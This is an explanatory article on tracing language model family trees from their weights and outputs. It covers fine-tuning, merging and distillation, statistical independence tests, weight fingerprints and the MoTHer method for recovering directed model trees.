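# Reconstructing the family trees of language models from their weights and outputs

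## How language models descend from one another

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers rarely build one from scratch. They usually alter a model that someone else has published and publish the result, which other developers may alter in turn. Researchers call the earlier model the parent and the later one the child, and the chain of models behind a given model is its lineage. Lineage matters because a child can inherit its parent's flaws and fall under its parent's licence. Often nobody has recorded the lineage, so researchers try to reconstruct it from the numbers inside the models or from the text the models produce.

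### Weights and where they come from

A language model's weights are the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. A model of ordinary size has several billion weights, arranged in matrices that are stacked in layers. The architecture determines how many layers there are and how they connect. Training from scratch starts with random initialization, in which a program sets the weights to random values. Pretraining then produces a base model by running the network over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to improve its predictions of the next word.

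A trained model's weights still reflect the random values they started from. Many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same thing. For example, reordering the neurons inside a layer, together with their connections, changes no output. Two training runs from different random draws end far apart in their weights even on the same data, whereas a model that starts from another model's weights tends to stay near them. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) cites both findings to explain why models fall into families by weight. Architecture is a much poorer guide to ancestry, and the paper gives the example of DINO, MAE and CLIP, three image models that share one architecture but have no common ancestor. The annotation rules in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the open-model ecosystem, likewise count a model as derived if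 it reuses another's weights, but not if it only uses the same architecture or code.

### Making a new model from an old one

Six methods matter most for lineage. They differ in what reaches the child and in how many parents it has.

| Method | What the developer does | What passes to the child | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the parent further on a smaller, more specific set of examples | All the weights, slightly changed, and much of the behaviour | One |
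| Continued pretraining | Trains the parent further on a large body of text, such as program code | All the weights, usually changed more, and part of the behaviour | One |
| LoRA | Freezes the parent's weights and trains a small addition to some of them | The weights plus the addition, and much of the behaviour | One |
| Quantization | Rounds the weights to fewer bits | The weights in coarser form, and nearly all the behaviour | One |
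| Merging | Combines the weights of several models | A blend of weights and of behaviour | Two or more |
| Distillation | Trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher | Behaviour only | No parent by weights; one or more teachers |

Fine-tuning can change a model's weights very little. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a tool for checking lineage, compares models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 2, scored 0.9998 against its parent. A copy of Mistral-7B, quantized to about 4 bits per weight, scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The parent is easy to identify in both cases, but it is harder to tell how the new model was made from it, and the tool misclassified the Nous-Hermes fine-tune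 as a quantized copy.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) saves memory by restricting how fine-tuning can change the weights. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix *W* in the parent, the child uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* is 4,096 × *r* and *A* is *r* × 4,096. With *r* = 16, the developer trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *BA* has rank at most *r*, meaning that all its columns are combinations of just *r* of them. Two LoRA children of the same parent, with ranks *r*₁ and *r*₂, therefore differ by a matrix of rank at most *r*₁ + *r*₂, as Horwitz and colleagues point out, while unrelated models show no such pattern.

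The simplest merge is a weighted average. For each matrix, the developer computes α₁*W*₁ + α₂*W*₂ + …, where the α's add up to one. The parents are normally fine-tunes of the same base, so their weights are already close. Because a merged model has several parents, a collection that includes merges is not a tree. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a census of 1.86 million models, avoids this complication by leaving merges out of its genetic analysis.

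Distillation is different because the student need not share any weights, or even an architecture, with its teacher. Bin Adil and Aamir state that no comparison of weights can detect it. A student may start from random weights or from an existing model. In the second case it has two lineages, because its weights descend from one model and part of its behaviour from another. Researchers disagree on whether a student counts as a descendant of its teacher. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) lists distillation among the ways of producing a child model, but the weight-based rule in *Economies of Open Intelligence* leaves it out.

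### Why the record is poor

Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model, held about 2.9 million models in July 2026, including image and audio models as well as language models. An uploader can attach a model card, a text file that describes the model, and name the parent in its base_model field. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation lists four relations to a base model: adapter (which covers LoRA), merge, quantized and finetune. It allows a merge to have several parents and has no entry for distillation. Both the card and the field are optional, and the site does not verify what an uploader enters.

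In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues examined the documentation of more than 800,000 models. About 36% had no model card. The researchers used a language model to read the remaining cards and found that roughly 35% of them had no useful information about the model's origin, which brought the undocumented share to about 60% of all models. Many of the other cards named only the root of the family and skipped the generations in between. After reading 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the actual parent, so perhaps a fifth of all models have a documented parent.

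Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorDex*, a system for storing models compactly, examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found usable base-model information in 25.8%. This is close to the "fewer than 30%" that Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) reported in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*. The drop from 40% in the 2024 count does not show a decline, because that count accepted any useful text in a card, while the 2026 count looked only for the tag. The information was missing for 54.3% of the top fifth of models by downloads and for more than 88% of the little-used ones. Base models, which have no parent to name, account for almost none of the missing information, because fine-tuned derivatives made up 99.6% of the site's models by 2025. Lan and colleagues also note that users often copy metadata from other repositories or edit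 it in ways that break the true lineage, so a completed field can still be wrong.

Prediction can fill in some of the blanks. Ajibode and colleagues trained classifiers on the configuration files and tags of 317,133 language models to guess, among other things, which method had produced each child model. This raised the number of lineage chains with a known method at every step from 31,795 to 131,788. But the classifiers learn from uploaders' entries, including the errors, and they assume the listed links between parent and child are correct. Checking those links requires evidence from the models themselves. When a company offers a model only through a chatbot or a paid interface, outsiders can't see its weights and can examine only its answers.

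### Distances and trees

Reconstruction usually starts from a distance matrix, a table with one row and one column per model, in which each cell records how much two models differ. Suppose models A and B are at distance 1, B and C are also at distance 1, and A and C are at distance 2. The natural way to draw this is a line with B in the middle. This drawing is an unrooted tree, which shows which models are near each other but not which came first. It is consistent with three histories: A is the parent of B and B is the parent of C, C is the parent of B and B is the parent of A, or B is the parent of both A and C.

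A rooted tree specifies a single history of descent. In the model tree that Horwitz and colleagues define, the base model is the root, an arrow runs from each parent to each child, and every model except the root has exactly one parent. Distances between models can't determine the direction of the arrows, because A is as far from B as B is from A. The direction has to be inferred from other evidence, such as dates or a property of the weights that changes steadily in one direction during training. Dates are of limited use because Hugging Face began logging them in March 2022, and every older model on the site has the same date.

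Biologists have standard methods, such as neighbour joining, for turning a distance matrix into a tree. These methods place every compared item at the tip of a branch, which suits living species because their common ancestors are extinct. A language model's parent, however, is often still online and may be in the sample. If B is the parent of A and C, a dendrogram (a branching diagram with all the models at its tips) will show B as a sibling of A and C, joined to them at a point that does not represent an actual model.

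Two models can be similar because one descends from the other, because both descend from a third, or because their developers used much the same data and methods. The last case is convergence, as with the separately evolved wings of birds and bats. Comparing full sets of weights helps distinguish convergence from shared ancestry, because independent training runs end up with very different weights. Comparing outputs helps much less, because two models with no common ancestor may both have been trained on the same encyclopedia and will answer many questions alike.

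### Testing a resemblance

A provenance test is a statistical test of whether one model derives from another. Its null hypothesis, the explanation that the tester tries to rule out, is that the developers trained the two models independently, from separate random starts. The p-value is the probability of a similarity score at least as high as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose a suspicious pair scores 0.8, and 9 of 999 pairs of unrelated models score 0.8 or more. Including the suspicious pair, 10 of 1,000 pairs score that high, so the p-value is about 0.01.

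The 999 scores form the background distribution, and a similarity score means little without one. Bin Adil and Aamir measure how the spread of a model's weights changes from layer to layer, and they report that unrelated models typically correlate at 0.3 to 0.7. On this measure, a correlation of 0.6 is therefore no evidence that two models are related. The choice of background pairs also matters, because if the models in those pairs differ widely in architecture and training data, two unrelated models that share both will score unusually high and look related.

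A p-value of 0.01 means that two unrelated models would look at least this similar about 1% of the time, not that there is a 1% chance the models are unrelated. Someone who compares a model with 1,000 unrelated candidates should therefore expect about ten of them to reach that p-value by chance. Even a convincing result doesn't show which model descends from the other, or whether both descend from a third.

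### From inheritance to selection

Even if the family tree is correct, the population of models may not evolve by selection. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007), a paper in the philosophy of biology, gives three conditions: the members of a population vary, the variation causes them to reproduce at different rates, and the variation is inherited. A language model reproduces when somebody makes a new model from it. Human choice can be part of this process, since Godfrey-Smith attaches no theoretical importance to the distinction between natural selection and selection by a breeder. Copying need not be exact. If the other conditions hold, it is enough that children resemble their parents more than they resemble models picked at random.

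The strictest condition is that the trait must cause the difference in reproduction. Richard Lewontin's well-known 1978 formulation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, requires only that different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Godfrey-Smith shows that this is too broad. If many developers choose a model because it runs on a laptop, and it also happens to refuse few requests, low refusal will spread through the population along with small size. Biologists call this hitchhiking, because nobody chose the model for its low refusal and the trait brought it no extra descendants.

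Drift is change in a population of models that occurs because chance affects which ones leave descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates it with a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. Colour plays no part in the draw, yet a small handful may well have different proportions of each colour from the urn. When a few models produce most of the children, those few are like the small handful, and their traits may well occur in different proportions from those in the whole population.

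Transmission bias is change that occurs because children differ from their parents in a consistent direction. It can look like selection. Suppose one model refuses 20% of a set of requests and another refuses 60%, for an average of 40%. If the first has one child and the second has three, all faithful copies, the children average 50%. If each has two children, and fine-tuning makes every child refuse 10 percentage points more than its parent, the children also average 50%. Only the first case could be selection, and the second model's extra children may instead be due to luck or hitchhiking.

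A family tree alone can establish inheritance at most, and establishing it for a particular trait also requires measuring that trait in parents and children. The biologist John Endler, in the conditions for natural selection that Godfrey-Smith quotes, requires the resemblance between parents and children to be at least partly independent of a common environment, which for models includes the training data that everyone uses. Counting the branches shows that some models have more children than others, if undocumented children do not distort the count. But it does not show whether developers picked a model for the trait in question, for its licence, or because it was the first one they found.

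## Testing whether two models began from the same random weights

Every model's weights trace back to a base model and, before that, to its random initialization. If the untrained network counts as an ancestor, two models share an ancestor exactly when their lineages lead back to the same initialization. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) presents a provenance test based on this idea. The null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are statistically independent, which follows if developers initialized the models independently.

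Zhu and colleagues treat only the initial weights as random. Everything else, including the training data and the order of the examples, is part of a fixed procedure that turns initial weights into final ones. Two models with independent initial weights therefore count as independent even if they learned from the same data, or if one learned from the other's outputs. This makes the hypothesis the cleanest formal version of "no common ancestor", because neither convergence nor distillation can make it false. Comparisons of outputs do not separate shared weights from shared training data in this way. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) measured how much models' most likely next words overlap. After a correction for shared vocabulary, models with the same training data but no shared weights scored 0.35, and fine-tuned models scored 0.33 against their base models.

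An initialization program generates "random" weights from a starting number, called a seed, and always produces the same weights from the same seed. Two developers who happened to use the same program, architecture and seed would therefore start from identical weights. The null hypothesis would then be false, even though neither developer had stolen from the other.

### Copies made by reordering hidden units

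Nearly all language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block contains a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which computes thousands of intermediate values, called hidden units, and outputs weighted sums of them. Suppose an MLP has two hidden units and outputs 2*h*₁ + 5*h*₂. Swapping the units, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, gives 5*h*₂ + 2*h*₁, which is the same number. In a real MLP, the swap reorders the rows of the incoming weight matrices and the columns of the outgoing one, but doesn't change what the network computes.

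The order of a model's hidden units makes no difference to training. Every hidden unit's starting weights are drawn from the same distribution, so all orders are equally likely at the start. Standard training algorithms then apply the same rule to every unit, so reordering the starting weights would simply reorder the final weights. Training was therefore exactly as likely to produce a reordered copy as the model itself, a property statisticians call exchangeability. This lets a tester simulate the results of other training runs by shuffling the units, without training anything. The argument would fail if the algorithm set each unit's learning rate according to its position, but Zhu and colleagues expect their assumptions to hold for most models.

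The tester measures how similar model 1 is to model 2, then shuffles model 1's hidden units *T* times and measures how similar each shuffled copy is to model 2. If the models are independent, the original order of the units has no special relation to model 2, so the original score is equally likely to take any rank among the *T* + 1 scores. If the models are related, each hidden unit in model 1 corresponds to the unit in the same position in model 2, and shuffling breaks that correspondence. The p-value is (1 + *k*)/(*T* + 1), where *k* is the number of shuffled copies more similar to model 2 than the original is.

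For example, suppose *T* = 19 and we measure similarity by the distance between the two sets of weights. If the original is at distance 50 from model 2 and the 19 copies are at distances between 68 and 71, the original is the closest of the 20, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. If the original in another pair is at distance 70 and seven of the copies are closer, the p-value is 8/20, or 0.40, which is no evidence that the models are related.

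The shuffled copies provide the background distribution, so the tester does not have to find a fair set of unrelated models. The proof also assumes nothing about model 2 except that it is independent of model 1, so a developer can test someone else's model without trusting their account of how it was made.

### A faster statistic and its results

With 99 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and a p-value of one in a million would take about a million comparisons. Zhu and colleagues avoid making so many comparisons by using a statistic whose distribution they know in advance. They compute the cosine similarity between every hidden unit of model 1 and every hidden unit of model 2, then find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. If the models are related, most units pair with the unit at the same position, whereas the pairing is a random shuffle if they are independent.

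Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the pairing is to the original order. For *h* units it is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*h*(*h*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between the positions of two paired units. If four units pair as 1–1, 2–2, 3–4 and 4–3, then Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A standard formula converts the correlation into a p-value. The researchers ran this test on both the weights leading into the hidden units and the units' activations, the values they take when the model processes an input. Reordering the units in one block does not affect the other blocks, so each block gives a separate p-value, and the researchers combined these into one for the whole model.

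The tests covered 21 public models with the architecture of Meta's Llama-7B. These models fall into six families and form 210 pairs: 69 related and 141 independent. For all 69 related pairs, both versions of the faster statistic gave p-values no higher than 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can hold. The distance with 99 copies gave 0.01, its lowest possible p-value. Among the independent pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the theory predicts. Llama 2 and the first LLaMA, which Meta trained separately, had p-values between 0.25 and 0.98, depending on the statistic.

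The test still detected the relationship after long fine-tuning. Llemma, a mathematics model, is a fine-tune of Code Llama, which is a fine-tune of Llama 2. The two steps added about 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 was trained on, and the p-value was still as small as the computer could represent. A comparison of next-word probabilities did much worse. By that measure, Code Llama was further from its parent Llama 2 than two independently trained models were.

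The test also indicated that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model of uncertain origin, began from the same random weights as Llama 2-70B. The p-value was again the smallest the computer could represent. Two other models with the same architecture had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54 against Llama 2-70B, so the shared architecture does not explain Miqu-70B's result.

### Matching activations across architectures

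These tests require two models of the same shape with their hidden units still in corresponding order. For other cases, Zhu and colleagues designed a test that compares two ways of pairing hidden units between the models. In a Llama-style MLP, each hidden unit is the product of two values, the "gate" and the "up" value, each with its own incoming weights. The tester runs the same text through both models and pairs their units by gate values, then again by up values. If one model descends from the other, both pairings should match the same units, whatever order the units are in. If the models are independent, the pairings agree only by chance.

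The test works across different architectures because it compares how units respond to the same text rather than the weights at the same position in two files. The models can have different numbers of hidden units, and a block near the bottom of one can match a block near the top of the other. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, has no gate in its MLPs, so the researchers trained a gated MLP to imitate each model's original one and ran the test on the imitations. The result was 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and one of its fine-tunes, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and its independently trained predecessor.

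However, no theorem guarantees the p-value. The researchers conjecture, but do not prove, that reordering the gate values without reordering the up values in the same way always changes the output. Their support is empirical. The scores of the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and all related pairs scored at the computer's numerical limit. With 32 blocks per pair, the independent pairs give about 4,500 block-level scores. These are enough to check how often unrelated blocks score below 0.01, but far too few to check a score of 10⁻⁶¹, which is better read as very strong evidence than as an error rate.

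Zhu and colleagues also checked whether similar training could cause false alarms. They trained two models of the OLMo architecture on the same data, with different initial weights and a different order of examples. At four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens, no statistic fell below 0.01. The lowest was 0.027, from the activation-matching test. But 18 billion tokens is less than 1% of the training of Llama 2, so the experiment does not show how similar two such models become after full training. This limitation hardly matters for the exact tests, because their proof holds for any amount of training.

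In another experiment, the researchers replaced the MLPs in Vicuna 1.5, a fine-tune of Llama 2, one at a time with MLPs trained from random weights to imitate the originals. Under activation matching, every replacement still matched the corresponding MLP in Llama 2, with scores from 10⁻⁶¹⁴ to 10⁻²⁶. The two models were still related overall, but each new MLP had inherited only the behaviour of the one it replaced. An activation match in a single component is therefore weaker evidence of copied weights than a match found by the exact test.

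### Testing single components

A developer may reuse only part of a model, so Zhu and colleagues also compared blocks and matrices individually. Meta had announced that it made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, that is, by removing parts of it. Each of the smaller model's 28 blocks matched one of the larger model's 32, in the same order. The larger model's blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 had no match, which suggests that Meta removed blocks at regular intervals. Meta also cut each remaining MLP from 14,336 hidden units to 8,192, and the units it kept came from throughout the original MLP.

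The method worked less well on the smaller Llama 3.2-1B, which Meta pruned more heavily. Three of its 16 blocks had no match, so a component can fail the test even when its model has a known parent.

StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a hybrid-architecture model, contains some layers from Mistral-7B. Comparing one of the attention matrices in its first block with Mistral's gave a p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰. (Attention matrices control how the model combines information from different words.) Two of the block's three MLP matrices gave p-values of 0.52 and 0.72. Someone who tested only those two would have concluded that the block was new.

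### How little fine-tuning moves the weights

Independence tests work after long fine-tuning because fine-tuning changes the weights so little. In *HuRef*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured this by writing each model's weights as one long list and computing the cosine similarity between lists. Ten descendants of LLaMA-7B had similarities to it between 0.9958 and 0.9998, while four independently trained models of the same size had similarities between 0.0095 and 0.0151. These correspond to angles of about 1 to 5 degrees for the descendants and about 89 degrees for the independent models.

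The direction of the weights settles during pretraining. Zeng and colleagues saved a small model every 50,000 steps and compared each version with the next. The similarity rose from 0.56 between the first two versions to 0.94 between the last two. They also trained four models on the same data with different seeds. These scored only 0.02 against one another on a related measure, so shared data alone did not make their weights similar.

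A related measure uses products of weight matrices that stay the same when the hidden units change order. Zeng and colleagues call these products invariant terms and convert them into computer-generated pictures of dogs so that people can compare models by eye. Among 24 independently trained models, most pairs scored close to zero, but Meta's OPT-6.7B and OPT-30B scored 0.46 with each other.

A model can move far from its base and still work. Code Llama does, though its weights have a cosine similarity of only 0.69 with those of Llama 2. Zeng and colleagues also argued that a model cannot move far without losing its abilities, because when they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with an added penalty on similarity to the original, its average benchmark score fell from 62.5 without the penalty to 40 at a cosine of 0.97, and to 33, little better than guessing, at 0.87. It seems more plausible that the penalty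 pushed the weights in a harmful direction, whereas long training on useful data can move them just as far without damage.

### Traces of the seed

The figure for Code Llama comes from *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which looked for a mark that is present before training starts. The researchers fed 10,000 sequences of random tokens to an untrained model. Its next-token predictions should have been evenly spread, but about 20% of the tokens accounted for the predictions on 80% of the inputs. The preferred tokens depended on the seed. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) attributes such preferences to the transformer's structure and uses them for the same purpose.

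Training nearly wipes out the preferences. The rank correlation between a model's early and later preferences fell to about 0.006, then levelled off. To detect such a faint trace, Tong and colleagues run the same random inputs through both models and find the outputs that each model favours least. For every output on both lists, they measure how closely its values in the two models correlate across the inputs. They then compare these correlations with correlations between random numbers to get a p-value.

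The researchers trained four small models on about 10 billion tokens of the same text in the same order, varying only the random seed. Each trained model matched its own untrained version, with p-values from 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.007. Comparisons between trained models and untrained ones from other seeds gave p-values no lower than 0.035. The test could therefore distinguish the models' origins even though their training data was identical.

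Next, Tong and colleagues continued training one of these models on program code. Their test still detected its origin, but four other fingerprints fell below 0.8, the researchers' threshold for a match. The cosine of all weights, for instance, was 0.585. An unrelated model trained on the same code scored only 0.301, so the cosine still ranked the true descendant first. The fingerprints failed largely because the threshold was fixed. Unrelated models scored far higher here than the 0.01 or so that Zeng and colleagues found for large models, so a threshold chosen for one set of models may not suit another.

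The methods differ most on Llama 2 and Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained further on about 500 billion tokens. Tong and colleagues ran their own test and also computed both cosine measures.

| Measure | Code Llama against Llama 2 | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| P-value from matched hidden units (Zhu and colleagues) | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less | Spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
| Cosine of all weights (Zeng and colleagues) | 0.69 | About 0.01 for models of this size |
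| Cosine of invariant terms (Zeng and colleagues) | 0.34 | Mostly near 0, but 0.46 for one pair |
| P-value from traces of the seed (Tong and colleagues) | 0.002 | 0.035 or higher in the four-seed experiment |

The two OPT models scored higher on the invariant terms than a real parent and child, so no single threshold can classify both pairs correctly. Another fingerprint, which compares the spread of the attention weights from layer to layer, has the same problem. It was central to a 2025 dispute over Huawei's Pangu model, and it gave 0.948 for Code Llama and 0.950 for an unrelated pair of small models. The trace of the seed was detectable but weak in Code Llama, whereas another descendant of Llama 2, fine-tuned on only 5 million tokens, scored 10⁻⁴¹.

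Most fine-tunes are much easier to trace. On a benchmark of 58 models, Tong and colleagues report an AUC (the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one) of 0.992. Two older methods scored 0.994 and 0.995. In the 2026 conference version, Tong and colleagues warn that such easy tests may give "a false sense of safety". The same caution applies to *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026), which reports perfect classification of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs with a method that also pairs up matching parts of the weights. Even with no errors on 90 unrelated pairs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%.

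None of these results covers a developer who wants to hide a model's origin. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports that deliberate evasion completely defeated ten recently proposed fingerprinting schemes while the models remained useful.

### What a positive result leaves open

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that two models share some ancestry, but not how they are related. Llama 2 and Code Llama are parent and child, while Vicuna 1.5 and Code Llama are siblings, both derived from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues count both pairs as related. Both have p-values at the lower limit of what the computer can represent, so the p-values can't show which pair is closer. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave reconstructing a full family tree to future work.

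Similarity scores can also help place models within the tree. Chinese-LLaMA is a version of LLaMA-7B with further pretraining on Chinese text, and Chinese-Alpaca had the same kind of pretraining plus fine-tuning on instructions. On the invariant terms, Zeng and colleagues found a similarity of 0.936 between LLaMA and Chinese-LLaMA, 0.974 between Chinese-LLaMA and Chinese-Alpaca, and 0.914 between LLaMA and Chinese-Alpaca. Subtracting each score from 1 gives distances of 0.064, 0.026 and 0.086. The two shorter distances add up to 0.090, close to the longest, so Chinese-LLaMA belongs between the other two.

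But the distances don't show which model descends from the other. In this case, we know that LLaMA came first only from the documentation. Horwitz and colleagues infer the direction of descent from the weights themselves, which lets them recover a directed tree.

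## MoTHer: a directed tree recovered from weights

MoTHer (Model Tree Heritage Recovery) uses models' weights to work out which models in a collection are the parents of which others. Horwitz and colleagues published it in 2024, at first under the title *On the Origin of Llamas*. It assigns a parent to every model except the bases, whereas an independence test gives a p-value for a pair of models. MoTHer first groups the models into families by the distance between their weights, which is much larger for unrelated models than for related ones. Within each family, it then finds the tree that best fits both the distance between every two models and a clue about which of them came first.

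### Distance between relatives

For two fully fine-tuned models *u* and *v*, MoTHer measures the straight-line distance between each pair of corresponding weight matrices and takes the average over the layers:

*d*(*u*, *v*) = (1/*L*) Σ ‖*u*ₗ − *v*ₗ‖

Here *L* is the number of layers and *u*ₗ is the matrix in layer *l* of model *u*. The first version of the paper instead used the largest single difference between corresponding weights. That measure correlated at 0.99 with the number of parent–child steps between two models.

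Geometry helps explain why a model's parent is usually its closest relative. Suppose B and C are both children of A, and fine-tuning moved each of them a distance of 1. Separate training runs mostly change the weights in unrelated ways, and unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost at right angles. By Pythagoras's theorem, B and C are about 1.4 apart, so each is closer to A than to the other. If C is instead a child of B, it is 1 from B and about 1.4 from A. Horwitz and colleagues checked this on three fine-tunes of one image model that differed only in their random seed, and all three were closer to the parent than to one another.

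LoRA models need a different distance. MoTHer subtracts one model's weight matrix from the other's in each layer and takes the highest rank among the results. A child trained with rank 64 is therefore at distance 64 from its parent and at most 72 from a sibling trained with rank 8. Rounding errors would give almost any difference full rank, so MoTHer ignores directions in which the matrices differ by less than a small threshold. Using the ordinary distance for LoRA models of varying rank reduced accuracy from 1.0 to 0.78.

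### Kurtosis as a clue to direction

Distances can't show which of two models is the parent, so Horwitz and colleagues infer the direction from kurtosis, which measures how far a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. If μ is the mean of the weights *x*, then

kurtosis = average of (*x* − μ)⁴ ÷ [average of (*x* − μ)²]²

If five of ten weights are 1 and the other five are −1, none is extreme and the kurtosis is 1. If eight are 0, one is 1 and one is −1, the kurtosis is 0.2/0.2², or 5. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Doubling every weight doesn't change the kurtosis, because it depends on the shape of the distribution and not on the size of the weights. A model's score is the sum of its layers' kurtosis values.

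The researchers followed models through training and found that weight kurtosis rises almost steadily during pretraining and falls almost steadily during fine-tuning. So if one fine-tuned model descends from another, the parent should have the higher kurtosis. They suggest that a large general dataset requires more diverse weights, including more extreme ones, than a narrow task does.

The same fall could occur whether or not the model was becoming more specialized, because any small change unrelated to the existing values would lower the kurtosis of weights with many extreme values. For example, if the pretrained weights have a kurtosis of 6, and fine-tuning adds unrelated changes that follow a bell curve and have 1% of the weights' variance, the kurtosis drops to about 5.94.

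To test how reliable the clue is, the researchers fine-tuned image models on a standard set of labelled pictures, with five models at each of nine learning rates. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. At the seven lower rates, kurtosis fell steadily until the models had mostly finished learning, then became noisy. At the two highest rates, training failed and the steady fall disappeared.

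Horwitz and colleagues also tried the mean, variance, skewness and entropy of the weights, but only kurtosis changed consistently. It did so only in the dense layers, not in the attention mechanism's query, key and value matrices. They made these comparisons on the same five base models they used to test the whole method, so the method may be less accurate on new models.

### Finding the cheapest tree

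MoTHer assigns a cost to every possible arrow from a parent *i* to a child *j*:

*M*ᵢⱼ = *D*ᵢⱼ + λ(*K*ᵢⱼ ⊕ *T*ᵢⱼ)

*D*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the two models. *K*ᵢⱼ is 1 if *i* has lower kurtosis than *j*, and 0 otherwise. *T*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the step from parent to child was general training, and 0 if it was specialization. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when *K* and *T* differ and 0 when they match. For ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty λ therefore applies to an arrow when the proposed parent has the lower kurtosis. The researchers set λ in proportion to the average distance, so that the penalty can affect the result without ruling out any arrow.

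For example, suppose A, B and C have kurtosis scores of 50, 48 and 45, the steps between them were fine-tuning, and λ is 2.

| Arrow | Distance | Penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B → A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B → C | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C → B | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| A → C | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C → A | 4 | 2 | 6 |

A directed spanning tree is a model tree that includes every model in the family, and three models can form nine of them. Three of these tie at a total distance of 5: the chain A → B → C, the same chain reversed, and the tree with B as the parent of both A and C. Adding the penalties raises the total to 9 for the reversed chain and 7 for the tree with B as the base. The chain from A to C stays at 5, so MoTHer returns it.

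With 21 models there are about 3 × 10²⁶ possible trees, far too many to compare one by one. The Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm, published in the 1960s, directly finds the tree whose arrows have the lowest total score. It starts by choosing the lowest-scoring arrow into each model from a possible parent. In the example, B becomes the parent of A and C, and A becomes the parent of B. A and B can't be each other's parents, so the algorithm removes the higher-scoring of the two arrows, B → A. This leaves A without a parent, so it becomes the base. In a larger collection, a model in such a loop may have a good candidate parent outside it. The algorithm therefore temporarily treats the loop as a single model, finds the lowest-scoring arrow into it, and then decides which arrow inside the loop to drop.

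### Results on known trees

Horwitz and colleagues tested MoTHer on more than 500 models, mostly image models they fine-tuned themselves so that they knew the true trees. Their standard collection has five families of 21 models each. Each family starts from a different vision transformer (a transformer that processes images) with about 86 million weights. This base has four children, and each child has four of its own, trained on a different task from their parent's. A prediction counts as correct only if it has the right parent and the right direction, and random guesses would be correct about 5% of the time.

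Accuracy was 1.0 for LoRA models with varying ranks, 0.96 for LoRA models that all had the same rank, and 0.94 for full fine-tuning. For a mixed set, it was 0.83 according to the paper's results table but 0.9 according to its text. Accuracy was also lower on a tree with five levels, at 0.79.

With fully fine-tuned models, MoTHer had the most trouble with direction. In the first version of that experiment, it sorted all 105 models into the correct families but got 11 of the 100 arrows wrong. Ten of these errors were among the 20 arrows in the family descended from DINO, and the researchers blamed the kurtosis scores.

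Distance caused the one error on Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators. Its model cards describe five versions on four levels, connected by four arrows. MoTHer recovered three of them but made version 1.4 a child of version 1.3, when the two are siblings. The first version of the paper also tests MoTHer on five language models: Llama 2-7B, its chat version, Code Llama, and the versions of Code Llama for Python programming and for following instructions. MoTHer got all four arrows right, but four are too few to estimate an error rate.

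The method still works on heavily pruned models. The researchers built another collection with the same structure, on which accuracy was 0.89, and then pruned the models by setting their smallest weights to zero. Accuracy fell to 0.85 with 90% of the weights set to zero and to 0.68 with 99%. This is not very surprising, because kurtosis depends mainly on the largest weights, which this kind of pruning leaves unchanged.

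Quantization had even less effect. When the researchers quantized about half the models to 16 or 8 bits, chosen at random, average accuracy fell only from 0.89 to 0.883. But in this experiment each quantized model replaced its original, whereas Hugging Face often hosts the original alongside several quantized copies.

### What users must supply

Besides the weights, MoTHer needs users to specify how many families the collection contains and whether each model's training was general or specialized. Horwitz and colleagues consider the second requirement reasonable because people generally know whether a model is a foundation model or a specialized one.

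The choice between general training and specialization isn't always obvious. The researchers classed the Stable Diffusion versions as general training, since each was a better all-purpose model than the last, and the descendants of Llama 2 as specialization. But someone could reasonably have called Code Llama's long extra training general, and the penalties would then have favoured reversing each arrow.

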